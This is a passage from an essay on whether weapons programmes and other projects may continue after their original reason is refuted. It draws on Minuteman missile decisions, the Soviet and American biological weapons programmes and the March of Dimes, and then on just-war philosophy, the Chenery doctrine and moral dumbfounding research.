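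Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers a decade later, was then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. He and his colleagues thought of the Soviet leaders as Hitler with nuclear weapons, and believed that only an assured ability to destroy much of Soviet society would deter them. In an interview with The Real News Network, he recalled that people at the Pentagon broke security rules to tell him the new figure. He could not pass it on to RAND without everyone losing their access. In a passage from his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* that the interviewer read aloud, Ellsberg wrote that the figure had "virtually demolished" the premise that the Soviets were pursuing world conquest as Hitler had, because they had had three years to build a force that could disarm the United States and hadn't done so.

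Ellsberg's reasoning is a good argument against the fear of an early surprise attack, since a government set on one would not have let its best chance pass. It is a weaker guide to what Soviet leaders wanted in the long run, because their first ICBM was huge and clumsy and they had reason to wait for a better one. By about 1970 they had more ICBMs than the United States. The claim that America was behind and had to hurry collapsed in September 1961, but the longer competition continued.

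### Why a thousand Minutemen?

The main American answer to the gap was the Minuteman, a solid-fuelled ICBM that crews could launch quickly from underground silos. The White House received *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* within days of the revised estimate. In it, McNamara proposed having 900 Minutemen in silos and 100 on railway wagons by mid-1967, and explained why.

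McNamara wanted a force that could survive a Soviet attack, then strike the bombers and missiles the Soviets had not yet used, while holding enough in reserve to destroy their cities. He rejected a smaller force that could destroy only cities, because it would do nothing to limit the damage if deterrence failed and would make an American response to an attack on allies less believable. He also rejected a force big enough to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike, because he thought it probably wouldn't work and that trying to get one might provoke an arms race.

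McNamara's case for a force able to survive a sneak attack did not depend on a missile gap, and he had not invented it to replace one. Early in 1961, Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* had already reported that this was the aim and that he regarded counting Soviet missiles as meaningless arithmetic. The case was reasonable, but it did not necessarily justify a thousand missiles. McNamara still estimated that the Soviets had 25 to 50 launchers, and he thought they were building up at a deliberate pace, "not a crash program". He was confident of learning in time if they sped up, and was expanding Minuteman production so that new missiles would take about 26 months. Someone who believed this could have ordered fewer missiles and waited. His own calculations also showed the limits of damage limitation. In the middle case for 1967, his force would destroy 94 per cent of Soviet bomber bases but only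 7 per cent of any missiles in hardened silos. He thought such silos were a logical next step for the Soviets.

Ellsberg also recalled political and economic reasons for a large missile programme. By his account, McNamara said he couldn't really justify more than about 400 missiles, but that Congress would impeach him if he asked for fewer than 1,000. Ellsberg also said that an economist who advised Kennedy was recommending the programme as something the government could expand in a recession. These are his memories of other people's conversations, but a document from the time supports the political reason. In *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*, Taylor warned that McNamara's proposals, or anything lower, might require a major effort to change a widespread belief that security needed "ever-increasing strategic missile forces", a belief Kennedy had encouraged in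 two campaigns.

Ellsberg also repeated a complaint by Raymond Garthoff, an intelligence analyst who had worked on an official review of what the new estimate meant. Garthoff said the review considered whether American forces were still adequate, but nobody asked whether they might be too large. That may be true of his group, but according to Weapons and Warfare, the White House aide Carl Kaysen did ask whether the force goals were now too high. McNamara turned down an Air Force plan for 2,600 Minutemen, and in December 1961 he cancelled the railway version.

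The Minuteman force kept growing anyway. In October 1963 analysts put Soviet strength at 105 to 120 operational launchers, most of them unprotected, in an estimate since published by the State Department. The United States planned to have 600 Minutemen by the following summer. In a note from the same month, also published by the State Department, Kaysen set out the argument for going from 950 to 1,200, which was that the extra missiles would limit damage enough to be worth having but any beyond 1,200 would not. By December, officials were using a different measure, "assured destruction", the ability to destroy the Soviet Union as a society even after absorbing its attack. In *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, Gordon, the budget director, wrote that the 950 missiles already approved virtually met that standard under pessimistic assumptions. He still recommended building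 up to 1,200, only more slowly.

The government eventually stopped at 1,000 Minuteman missiles, the number McNamara had proposed in 1961 and, according to Ellsberg, had always had in mind. The strategic arguments kept the Air Force from getting more. They seem to have had much less to do with the choice of 1,000 over 400, since officials changed the purpose of the force between 1961 and 1963 and ended up with the same number.

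### Soviet inspectors in Maryland

The Soviet biological weapons programme also rested on a belief about a rival. In 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and in 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning them. Soviet officials thought the Americans were lying and secretly built what became the largest biological weapons programme in history. Ken Alibek, a physician and army colonel, became second-in-command of Biopreparat, the programme's nominally civilian arm, in 1988. He told Congress in *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* (1999) that he had charge of about 32,000 people at 40 sites.

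*Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) describes why people inside the Soviet programme found it plausible that the Americans were still secretly working on biological weapons. After 1969 the US Army kept a medical unit for defensive research at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the old centre of its weapons programme. Some of the former weapons scientists moved into the unit, and it kept growing. Biopreparat hid its own weapons work behind a medical front, so its managers found it easy to imagine that the Americans were doing the same.

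By 1991 Alibek had turned against the programme and lobbied to close it. Late that year he joined a thirteen-man delegation to inspect four American sites. At a briefing before they left, a Soviet military intelligence officer showed them satellite photographs of suspicious structures, and Alibek began to wonder whether his superior, Yury Kalinin, had been right to preserve the capacity to make weapons. Kalinin, who had an interest in the answer, told another delegate to "come back with evidence that the Americans are making weapons".

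The delegation landed in Washington on 11 December (Los Angeles Times, 2007). At Fort Detrick, a round building that the briefer had identified as a test chamber held a pile of grey powder. A colonel tasted it and found it was road salt. Fort Detrick had two anthrax specialists, while the Soviet programme had two thousand. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas, once a weapons plant, Alibek found a notebook in the dust with entries from 1973. Another officer stopped the bus to climb a suspicious tower, which turned out to hold water.

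Alibek concluded that the Americans no longer made biological weapons, but his military colleagues concluded that the Americans were good at hiding them. He conceded that there might be secret work elsewhere, though the Soviets had asked to see the sites they visited. The colonels took even frank answers and empty rooms as signs of concealment, so by then hardly anything the Americans could have shown them would have counted as evidence against a hidden programme.

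The delegates' ten-page report contained no evidence of an American programme. Kalinin and a colleague attached a summary claiming that it proved one existed, and sent both to the Kremlin with a recommendation from the army's biological directorate that Russia continue its offensive research. Kalinin didn't need a new rationale because he could preserve the old one by misreporting the evidence. According to Alibek, Biopreparat had lost most of its production capacity under Mikhail Gorbachev, and an American threat was Kalinin's best argument for keeping the organization alive. Alibek also came to believe that the most senior officials had known the truth since 1969, but he inferred this only from how good their spies were.

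Alibek called Kalinin's summary the last straw and resigned from Biopreparat, though he had other reasons to leave. He had written his letter of resignation from the army months earlier, after the failed coup of August 1991, and the Soviet Union had just dissolved, leaving him, a Kazakh, a foreigner in Moscow. Later in 1992 he fled with his family to the United States, where he went into the biodefence business. As a defector who sold biodefence, he had some motive to flatter his new country and to make germ weapons sound frightening, but neither motive bears much on his account of Kalinin's summary. His conduct also fits his story that the briefing shook his opinion and the inspection settled it, since he then resigned.

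In April 1992, President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to Russia's offensive biological weapons work. Russia never let foreign inspectors into its military biological laboratories, so outsiders can't tell how fully his officials obeyed.

### Nixon's decision

The American programme that the Soviet delegation was looking for had ended twenty-two years earlier. In 1942 Stimson, the secretary of war, told Roosevelt that biological warfare was "dirty business", and he was unsure of its military value. Alibek and Handelman recount that British and Canadian warnings about Germany helped persuade the Americans to begin, so this programme also started with a rival. Germany never used such weapons, but the programme continued after the war, first because of what Americans learned about Japan's germ warfare unit and then because of the Soviet Union.

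The US biological weapons programme had just come to fruition after 25 years when Nixon stopped it, according to *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the programme. On 25 November 1969 he renounced both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons, and over the next three years the United States destroyed its whole stockpile.

Nixon and his advisers decided that biological weapons were not worth having, whatever the Soviets did, because nobody could predict or control their effects and American nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. Unlike in the other cases, they had not discovered that the rival was weak, and the Soviets were in fact about to race ahead in secret. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, also argued that biological weapons could be a cheap way to kill on a nuclear scale, so by perfecting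 them the United States would show poorer countries how to threaten it.

Several circumstances made stopping easier. Nixon was new in office and had no stake in a programme built under earlier presidents. Few in the armed forces were attached to it. In May his staff had ordered a formal review, listed in the Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*, so officials had to justify the weapons again instead of defending next year's budget. Protesters against the Vietnam War had been picketing the laboratories. The government could stop without waiting for a treaty. It kept defensive research, which gave some of the scientists work, and handed much of Fort Detrick to cancer researchers, but about 2,200 people still lost their jobs.

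Keeping the defensive work reassured Americans who worried about giving up too much, but it also convinced Soviet officials that nothing had changed. According to Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, Nixon did not renounce toxins, the poisons that living things make, until February 1970, after Meselson had pressed the case. He renounced only the first use of chemical weapons.

Nixon was not generally inclined to abandon weapons when the reasons for them no longer held. Earlier in 1969 he had inherited Sentinel, a missile defence system that the previous administration had justified mainly as protection for American cities against China. It was unpopular in the cities that were to host it. He renamed it Safeguard, moved the planned sites away from those cities, and said its main purpose was now to protect Minuteman silos from the Soviet Union.

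### A charity that had won

The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, a peaceful organization, changed its purpose openly. Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938 to fight polio, and the public paid for it through an appeal known as the March of Dimes. According to the March of Dimes's own history, the foundation funded the search for a vaccine for seventeen years while volunteers helped people with the disease. Jonas Salk's vaccine succeeded in 1955.

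e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* recounts that David Sills, a Columbia University researcher then studying the foundation's volunteers, asked what would become of them once their job was done. In *The Volunteers* (1957), he described how organizations that reach or lose their goal often take up another, which he called the succession of goals. He expected the foundation to manage this, partly because many volunteers already valued it for more than its work on polio. In 1958 its leaders announced that it would work on birth defects and arthritis, and they dropped "infantile paralysis" from its name.

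Like Kalinin, the foundation's leaders ran a large organization and did not want to close it. Announcing a new purpose didn't prove that it was the best use of the money, and a new charity might have done more for children with birth defects. But the leaders admitted that the old job was nearly over, and they had to ask the public for money and help every January, so anyone who cared only about polio could refuse. If the new purpose was a mistake, it wasted some small donations, whereas building missiles for a mistaken reason can do far more harm.

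### Who decided, who knew and who could leave

| Programme | Who decided | Was the change announced? | Could members leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman missiles | Kennedy and McNamara, under pressure from the Air Force and Congress | Partly: officials said publicly that the gap did not exist, but kept the estimates secret | Yes, but without telling colleagues what they knew |
| Soviet biological weapons | The Kremlin, on reports from the people running the programme | No, the whole programme was secret | Alibek resigned, then fled abroad |
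| US biological weapons | Nixon, after a review | Yes, in a public statement | Many had to |
| Polio foundation | Its leaders, subject to donors and volunteers | Yes, with a new name | At any time |

The most important factor seems to be who passed the evidence to the person deciding. Kalinin stood to lose his organization if the inspectors found nothing, and he wrote the summary of what they found. In the missile case, the Air Force forecast the threat that its own missiles would answer. The Army and Navy offered competing, lower figures, which Ellsberg's Air Force colleagues called treasonous but which turned out to be nearly right. Nixon heard from advisers who would lose little if the biological programme closed.

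Secrecy also kept people from reconsidering. Ellsberg had learned something that undermined years of RAND's work but could not tell the colleagues who were still doing it, much as Rotblat could not tell his friends at Los Alamos why he was leaving. The government made the gist public on 21 October 1961, when Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, said in a speech that Ellsberg had influenced that the United States was well ahead. Ellsberg did not resign over the discovery and went on working on nuclear war plans, which shows that people who are free to leave may stay even when they are as shaken as he was.

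These cases don't show how often programmes continue after the reasons for them have gone. They are famous because something went strikingly wrong or, in Nixon's case, unexpectedly well. The accounts of two of them come mainly from insiders who broke with their employers and wrote books about it. Fewer memoirs come from people who quietly cancelled a project after hearing that a rival was weak, or who carried on for good reasons.

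Governments have also underestimated their rivals. After the war even Groves, who had been slow to rule out a German bomb, was confident that the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build one. In July 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviets might have an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, and more probably by mid-1953. They tested their first bomb eight weeks later. In 1965 McNamara said publicly that the Soviets had given up trying to match American missile numbers, just as they were starting to build in earnest. After 1991 the Americans who helped dismantle the Soviet biological weapons complex found it more extensive than most analysts had realized, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons*.

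## Can a good new reason justify work begun for another reason?

After the polio vaccine arrived, the polio foundation turned to birth defects. Children needed the help, and few people would say the change was wrong just because the foundation's volunteers had signed up to fight polio. If all reasons worked like this, a physicist who joined the Manhattan Project because of Hitler could stay because of Japan, provided that ending the war with Japan was a good enough reason to build the bomb.

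The philosopher T. M. Scanlon has given this view its best-known theoretical support. In *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon (2008) separates two judgements that people often confuse, whether an action is permissible and whether the person who did it decided in the right way. Suppose a tactical bombing raid and a terrorist attack kill the same number of civilians. Many people think the raid may be permissible but the attack isn't, and they attribute the difference to the aims of the pilots and the terrorists. Scanlon thinks this explanation is mistaken. In an exchange with Dancy on intention and permissibility, he argued that where such a killing is wrong, it is wrong because the benefit doesn't justify an exception to the rule against killing. People miss this, he thought, because they use the same moral principles both to decide what to do and to judge afterwards how others decided.

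On this view, whether a physicist could rightly stay at Los Alamos in June 1945 depended on the normative reasons at the time, not on his motive. Staying was permissible if finishing the bomb was the best way to end the war, even for a man who stayed for the salary, and impermissible if it wasn't, even for one who stayed out of anguish for the soldiers in the Pacific. Showing that a reason was a post-hoc rationalization would discredit the person who offered it but would not weaken the case for the project.

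According to Lisa Grover's review of *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon holds that permissibility "rarely" depends on the agent's reasons, so he allows that motives sometimes matter. One reason they matter is that they help to predict what a person will do next. Someone who breaks a promise in order to hurt you may well try again. Such predictions are important for a project that takes years. Suppose two generals both say that they want a bomb in order to end a war, but only one means it. They give the same orders until the enemy offers to surrender. Then the sincere general stops, and the other decides that the offer isn't good enough. Anyone thinking of working for them should care which one is sincere, because the likely harm is different.

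### Right intention and consent

The just war tradition gives motive a more direct role. Begby, Reichberg and Syse (2012), in *Ethics of War Pt II*, list right intention among the usual conditions for going to war, along with just cause, legitimate authority, proportionality, a reasonable hope of success and last resort. Right intention means that a government must be fighting for its just cause, not using it as cover for something else. By this standard, a good new reason can justify carrying on only if the people in charge are carrying on because of it.

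Suppose, though, that a government sends troops to stop a massacre in another country, mainly because it wants that country's oil. It seems wrong to order the troops home while the massacre is still going on. Philosophers disagree about how important the condition of right intention is. Steinhoff, in *Just Cause and 'Right Intention'*, holds that nobody can know whether a war has a just cause without checking the other valid conditions, but he leaves right intention out of that check. The government's motive becomes important when the massacre ends, because a government that came for the oil is likely to find reasons to stay. So the condition seems most useful as a guide to what people will do with the power they are asking for, which is a use Scanlon allows.

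A separate objection concerns consent, and what the leaders of a project owe the people they recruited. Suppose a woman gives blood for a study of diabetes, and the researchers use it to study something else. The other study may be more valuable, but she still has a complaint, because she never agreed to it. Physicists who had joined only to build a bomb before Germany did could make the same complaint once the bomb had a different purpose.

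Consent also affects how much risk people on a project may be asked to take. McMahan (2015), in *Proportionality and Time*, points out that people may choose to sacrifice their lives for others, at least up to a point, so deaths among volunteers don't normally make a war disproportionate. The same number of deaths could make it wrong for a government to order those people to fight. If their willingness makes the difference, it matters what they were willing to risk their lives for.

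Leaders can deal with this objection by asking again, as the polio foundation did with each year's appeal. Groves instead tried to limit the news about Germany. But even the consent of well-informed volunteers can't settle whether the work should continue. If Groves had told every physicist at Los Alamos about Germany and all of them had agreed to stay, the people of Hiroshima would have had just as much reason to object.

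The Australian philosopher John Forge makes a harsher case against weapons scientists. In *Designed to Kill* (2012) he argues that weapons research is wrong, partly because the designs it produces outlast the circumstances that seemed to justify them. This is a good reply to scientists who think of staying as the neutral choice. If making weapons needs a special justification, then a scientist who has lost his needs a new one, strong enough to have justified joining in the first place.

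However, a bomb designed only to deter Hitler would have outlasted Hitler too. Forge's point counts against the original reason as well as the new one, so it doesn't show that late reasons are worse than early ones. It does give people a reason to consider, before they start such a project, the harm that a weapon may do after its purpose has gone.

### Wars that change their cause

Philosophers have worked out the problem of changed reasons most fully for wars. Darrel Moellendorf calls the ethics of ending a war *jus ex bello*, as distinct from *jus ad bellum*, the ethics of starting one. Moellendorf (2015), in *Ending Wars*, argues that the two can give different answers about the same war. A government may start or continue a war only if it meets several conditions, including a just cause, proportionate costs, a likelihood of success and the lack of a peaceful alternative. But once the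 fighting starts, the facts and the evidence about them change, so a war can come to fail a condition that it used to meet, or to meet one that it used to fail.

In an earlier article, *Jus ex Bello* (2008), Moellendorf used the example of Iraq. Suppose the American invasion of 2003 had no just cause. Several years later, the war had plausibly become an effort to prevent the collapse of the Iraqi state, which might have led to civil war or ethnic cleansing. If dangers that serious would entitle an outside country to intervene, they could also entitle the army already there to stay. Moellendorf did not claim that the invasion was in fact unjust or that the danger was great enough. He added that a good reason for staying does not support the original decision to invade.

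He also noticed that causes of this kind are weak because they depend on a forecast of what would happen if the army left. In a poll of Iraqis in the summer of 2007, between 65 and 70 per cent said that the recent increase in American troops had made security worse, and 47 per cent wanted the Americans to leave immediately. The army itself might have been making the country unstable. Anyone who says "it will be worse if we stop" has to show that the harm will happen if they stop and that they can prevent it by continuing. The argument at Wilson's meeting, that the peace would fail unless the world knew about the bomb, was of this type.

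Moellendorf also points out that the other conditions for a just war all depend on its cause, which people who change their reasons tend to forget. A cost is proportionate to a particular benefit, and a war is likely or unlikely to succeed at a particular task, so a government with a new cause has to reassess every condition. A physicist who reasonably judged in 1942 that only an atomic bomb could protect his country from a German one couldn't conclude from this that the bomb was also necessary in the war with Japan.

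David Rodin agrees that it can be right to continue a war that was wrong to start, but he denies that this makes the war just. Moellendorf reports Rodin's analogy of a man who dangles somebody out of a window and then repents, but isn't strong enough to pull his victim back in. The man mustn't let go, but in Rodin's view he wrongs the victim for as long as he keeps dangling him. Moellendorf replies that the man's purpose has changed from terror to rescue. If a passer-by had snatched the victim from him and could only hold on and shout for help, nobody would accuse her of wronging the victim. Moellendorf concludes that the repentant attacker, who now holds on for the same purpose, isn't wronging the victim either.

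Rodin (2011), in *Ending War*, gives a better example for his side. A squatter in someone else's house knocks over a candle and starts a fire. He had no right to be there, but now he has to stay and put the fire out. Because he caused it, he may have a stronger duty to stay than a lawful guest would. Putting out the fire doesn't make him a lawful occupant. Rodin thinks the United States and its allies were in roughly this position just after they invaded Iraq and Afghanistan.

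The two philosophers would tell the wrongdoer to do the same thing, so they disagree mainly about how to describe it. Their dispute matters less for physicists who joined the Manhattan Project in good faith, who had no earlier wrong to make up for. But the squatter is a useful example even for them, because his new reason justifies only what it requires. He may stay until the fire is out, but he may not then move into the spare bedroom. Similarly, a scientist who stayed at Los Alamos to end the war with Japan needed another reason to remain after Japan surrendered.

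The Oxford philosopher Cécile Fabre thinks it matters where the new reason came from. In an example from Fabre's *War Exit* (2014), country A has unjustly attacked country B, and B's government takes advantage of a natural disaster to massacre a minority. A then has a strong reason to keep fighting in order to protect the minority. But if A's own invasion caused the chaos in which the massacre began, Fabre thinks A's right to stay depends on whom it would be protecting. If those people share the blame for the invasion, or presumably agreed to it, A should leave, because it would have to kill innocent people to protect them. If they had nothing to do with it, A may stay.

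This seems to reward aggressors, who could start a war hoping to acquire a better reason later. Fabre replies that other countries can still punish A's leaders for starting it. She also thinks it isn't always wrong to do something that gives someone else an incentive to do wrong. Police officers may shoot a suicide bomber to save 500 people, even if this shows a corrupt colleague how to frame an innocent man as a terrorist and kill him.

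Weapons programmes can create their own justification in the same way. A government that arms against a weak rival may frighten it into building up its own forces, and will then face a real threat. Its citizens are still entitled to protection despite their leaders' foolishness, but the leaders can't cite the new threat as proof that they were right to start arming.

Fabre also rules out some reasons for fighting on, such as avoiding a loss of prestige or keeping the jobs that a war economy provides. A generally may not go on killing people in B because making peace would leave it looking weak and tempt a third country, C, to attack. The people of B are innocent of C's plans, and A would be using them as a means to its own safety. She makes an exception if C would otherwise commit genocide or something as bad, and she puts a similar limit on countries that are fighting justly.

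A new reason has to justify what the project will do to the particular people it will harm, and a large benefit to somebody else may be the wrong kind of reason. This is a problem for anyone who wanted to use the bomb on Japan to make the Soviet Union more manageable. That result may have been worth having, but it wasn't a reason for killing people in Hiroshima, who had no part in the quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union.

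### What it costs to finish

Some new reasons are of the right kind but small, and whether they are big enough depends on how much of the project is left. Suppose a government starts a project that costs 100 and will prevent a harm of 200, measured in the same units. After it has spent 70, the threat vanishes. Then somebody notices that the finished project would have another use, worth 40. That use would not have justified starting the project, but finishing costs only another 30, so the government would gain 10 and should finish.

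The argument doesn't depend on the 70 already spent, so it doesn't make the sunk-cost error, though it resembles it. That error is carrying on with something because of what you have already spent on it. An official who says that stopping would waste 70 does make it, and his argument would apply equally if the new use were worth only 5 and finishing lost 25. A critic who says that it would be absurd to pay 100 for something worth 40 makes the same error in reverse, because the government can no longer choose to keep the 70.

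In Moellendorf's formula, B is the benefit of finishing, Ct the costs up to now and Cc the costs of completion, with both costs written as negative numbers. It is rational to finish as long as B + Ct + Cc > Ct. In the example, finishing leaves the government at 40 − 70 − 30 = −60, and stopping leaves it at −70. It will regret the whole affair, but finishing is the smaller loss. Ct appears on both sides and cancels out, so the test is whether B + Cc is greater than zero.

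Now suppose that the finished project would also do harm worth 60. This is a completion harm, meaning one that arises only if somebody finishes the project, so it still lies ahead however much the government has spent. At the start the threat outweighed this harm, because 200 − 100 − 60 is still a gain of 40. Now finishing would bring in 40, but the government would have to spend 30 and the project would do harm worth 60. That is a net loss of 50, so the government should stop.

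| Decision | Benefit | Still to spend | Result with no completion harm | Result with a completion harm of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, to meet the threat | 200 | 100 | +100 | +40 |
| Start, for the new use alone | 40 | 100 | −60 | −120 |
| Finish for the new use, after spending 70 | 40 | 30 | +10 | −50 |

As the work goes on, there is less money left to spend, so finishing looks like a better and better bargain. But the completion harm stays at 60 throughout. Even if the government had only one unit left to spend, it would need a new reason worth more than 61 to justify finishing. People who have worked on a bomb for three years may feel that most of the sacrifice is behind them, although none of the harm that finishing it would do to other people has happened yet.

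The other figures in the example are also uncertain. If the new use is only a forecast, it needs a better than 75 per cent chance of coming true for finishing to be profitable on average, even with no completion harm. If the last stage costs 41 instead of 30, finishing loses money. Rodin suggests demanding much stronger evidence for a revised estimate than for the original one, since the original turned out to be wrong.

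There may also be a cheaper way to get the same benefit. If finishing would cost another 30 and bring a benefit worth 40, the government would gain 10. If it could get that benefit another way for 10, it would gain 30 by switching. Moellendorf would let a government continue a war only if no diplomatic remedy were available, and would have it try to create one. A project continued for a new reason should have to pass a similar test, because people who have already built most of one solution are unlikely to look for others.

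Stopping can itself do harm. Rodin points out that losing a war harms a country in ways that never fighting would not have, so avoiding defeat becomes an additional aim once the war begins. He would require governments to weigh the possible harm of defeat before they start, but he doesn't let a country fighting an unjust war use it as a reason to continue. If a squatter has redirected his post to the house and will miss an important letter by leaving, that is his own problem. Groves's worry in March 1945 about the reputations of everyone who had authorized the bomb was much like the squatter's worry about his letter.

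The arithmetic is also too simple because it adds up gains and harms that fall on different people. Moellendorf (2023) compares two ways of judging whether the harms of war are proportionate. One weighs the total value gained against the total lost. The other depends on whether there is a principle that someone could justify to the people who might suffer and die. He argues that the second permits less harm, both at the start of a war and when deciding whether to continue it. Suppose the new use were worth 100, so that finishing gained 10 even after subtracting the completion harm. If that harm consisted of killing strangers who would get none of the benefit, a net gain of 10 would do little to justify it to them.

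### When the past costs are lives

Money already spent should not affect the decision to continue, but philosophers disagree about whether past deaths should. In McMahan's main example, a just cause is important enough to justify the unintended killing of up to 1,000 civilians. The war goes worse than anyone could reasonably have expected, and the army kills 1,000 civilians without achieving anything. Reliable evidence now shows that it could win, but that 500 more civilians would die. On what McMahan calls the Quota View, the army has already killed as many civilians as the cause justifies and must stop, even if only one more would die before it won. On the Prospective View, only future deaths count, so it may go on.

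McMahan was drawn to the Quota View but came to think it mistaken. Suppose the army withdraws, and a different country, which has killed nobody, could win the same war with the loss of 500 lives. The newcomer could surely go ahead, since the cause justifies the loss of up to 1,000. It would be strange to let the newcomer do this but forbid the original army to do the same thing in the same way, with the same loss of life. Rodin (2015), in *The War Trap*, calls such cases sunk-cost dilemmas. He thinks forward-looking reasons may make it permissible to contribute to a project that is unjust as a whole.

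Moellendorf and Fabre object that the Prospective View sets no limit to the killing. An army could kill 1,000 people, announce that victory would take only 900 more deaths, kill those 900, and then announce a new figure. McMahan replies that a long run of honest mistakes like this is extremely unlikely. Each failure should also make everyone trust the next forecast less, so further fighting would soon become disproportionate. His reply works if someone other than the army decides how much to trust its forecasts.

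In *Moral Sunk Costs*, Seth Lazar proposes a compromise, the Discount View, on which past deaths weaken the reasons for going on but never cancel them. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people. You can pull a lever that might stop it safely, but might instead send it round a loop, where it will kill one person and come back towards the five. You have already pulled the lever twice and killed two people. Lazar thinks you now owe the five less than you did at first, because you have given them a fair chance and done grave harm to others for their sake. But their lives are as valuable as ever, so it would still be worth risking somebody's finger to save them.

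Lazar thinks the discount disappears if five different people are now on the track, because you have done nothing for them yet. This matters greatly for substitute rationales, since a new reason often brings new beneficiaries, as it did when the bomb's purpose changed from stopping Hitler to sparing soldiers in the Pacific. Fabre also has some sympathy with the idea that a wholly unrelated cause begins a new war, so the count of the dead restarts at zero.

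That seems fair where the new cause really is separate. But then an organization that kept changing its reasons would never have its past losses counted against it, and officials would have a motive to present an old aim as a new one. It also conflicts with a favourite argument of wartime leaders, that the living must carry on so that the dead will not have died in vain. Uzan (2020) counts an "Addition" view among the four main positions in this debate, and McMahan himself thinks that victory can partly redeem earlier deaths. Fabre objects that either this means killing people for the sake of the dead, or the original cause alone justifies the fighting. In any case, victory in one cause doesn't obviously redeem deaths suffered for a different one.

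### New reasons and new decisions

American courts generally won't uphold a government agency's decision for reasons the agency didn't give when it made the decision. The rule goes back to *SEC v. Chenery Corporation*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1943. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had refused to let the managers of a utility company benefit fully from shares they had bought while it was being reorganized. The commission based its order on principles it thought courts had already established. The Supreme Court found that the earlier cases didn't support the order, refused to uphold it on grounds the commission hadn't used, and sent the case back. The commission then reached the same result for new reasons, drawn from its own experience and the law it administered, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1947.

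The court applied the rule to a much larger dispute in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The case concerned DACA, which protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. In 2017 the acting secretary of homeland security decided to end the programme because the attorney general had advised that it was illegal. After a judge found her explanation inadequate, her successor wrote a memorandum in 2018 that left the decision in place and added new reasons, some of them about policy. By five votes to four, the court refused to consider the new reasons. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the department could explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision for new reasons, but couldn't add new reasons to the old decision.

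The main argument for the rule is that it makes officials answer for the reasons they acted on and lets people respond to new ones before the decision is final. It also stops officials from adding a new reason without reconsidering the decision. The original decision to end DACA had not considered people who had planned their studies, jobs and families around the programme, and a department making a new decision would have to do so. In a dissent, Justice Kavanaugh argued that the rule applied to reasons lawyers invent in court, not to those a cabinet secretary gives herself. He thought the department could simply repeat her reasons in a new decision, so the ruling would achieve little except delay.

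Kavanaugh's objection would have more force if the new decision were a formality, but it shouldn't be one when a project changes its purpose. In the spring of 1945, a real decision would have required the officials in charge to set aside the decision to build a bomb against Germany and decide whether to build one for use against Japan. They would have had to compare the bomb with the other ways of ending the war, as Moellendorf's argument about changed causes also requires. They could have done this in secret. A few weeks' delay might have led to more deaths, but they didn't have to stop work while they deliberated.

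A scientist can do something similar without any officials, by treating the choice to stay as a new decision and leaving the old reason out of it. Doing this doesn't prove good faith, for a scientist or an agency. After the commission in the *Chenery* case lost in 1943, it came back with a better reason for the order it had originally wanted. It may have found the new reason convincing, or it may have been determined to reach that result whatever the court said.

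## What do people do when the reason for their choice is refuted?

In 1943 the Supreme Court rejected the Securities and Exchange Commission's reasons for a decision, and the commission had to decide the case again. Most people whose reason is refuted can carry on without reconsidering. Nobody has directly tested what weapons scientists do when their reason for working on a weapon is refuted, because an experiment would require recruiting physicists to race a rival to a bomb and then telling half of them that the rival had given up. But psychologists and political scientists have studied how students defend their moral judgements, voters defend a war and business students defend an investment.

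### Running out of reasons

*Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) reports interviews with about thirty students at the University of Virginia. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the students judged three stories and considered two unpleasant requests, one of which was to drink juice after a sterilized cockroach had been dipped in it. In the most famous story, an adult brother and sister on holiday sleep together once. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer played devil's advocate, answering each objection with details from the story. At the start, 20 per cent of the students said the couple's behaviour was OK, and by the end 32 per cent did. The rest still condemned it, and many of them said they couldn't explain why.

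Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues defined moral dumbfounding as "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons". Haidt concluded that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, and that the reasons people give for them are mostly rationalizations made up afterwards. In an interview with Sommers (2005), he said that some students had seemed flustered when they ran out of reasons, while others, whom his co-worker Scott Murphy called "comfortably dumbfounded", calmly told the interviewer that the act was just wrong.

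The study became very influential, although a Swedish psychology department published it as a report without peer review. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argued that the students had reasons all along, because they didn't believe the story. The researchers asked 24 students to rate parts of the story from 0 (not believable at all) to 100. The average rating was 25 for the claim that sleeping together would not damage the couple's relationship, and 20 for the claim that it would have no bad consequences for anyone.

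They then repeated the interview with 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved of the couple. None of the 19 who went on to hear the counterargument changed their verdict. On average, those who disapproved cited two harms from a printed list before the interviewer insisted that nobody had suffered or would suffer, and almost none afterwards. Most chose a statement saying that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. But when the interviewer asked whether they could believe that the couple's night together would have no bad consequences, all 21 said no, so they still believed the reason they had stopped giving. The interviewer pointed out this inconsistency to 17 of them, and all 17 agreed that they shouldn't have withdrawn their reasons. Most explained that they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were supposed to assume that nobody came to harm.

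In a final study of 53 students, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason for their judgment. They found 14 who believed the story was harmless and held that breaking a moral rule is wrong only if someone is harmed. Four of the 14 had nevertheless condemned the couple. In interviews, one of the four said he had only been reporting what society thinks. Another withdrew her verdict, and a third decided that harmless acts could be wrong after all. The fourth saw that his views conflicted but would not change any of them. Royzman and colleagues therefore put the rate of dumbfounding at one in 53.

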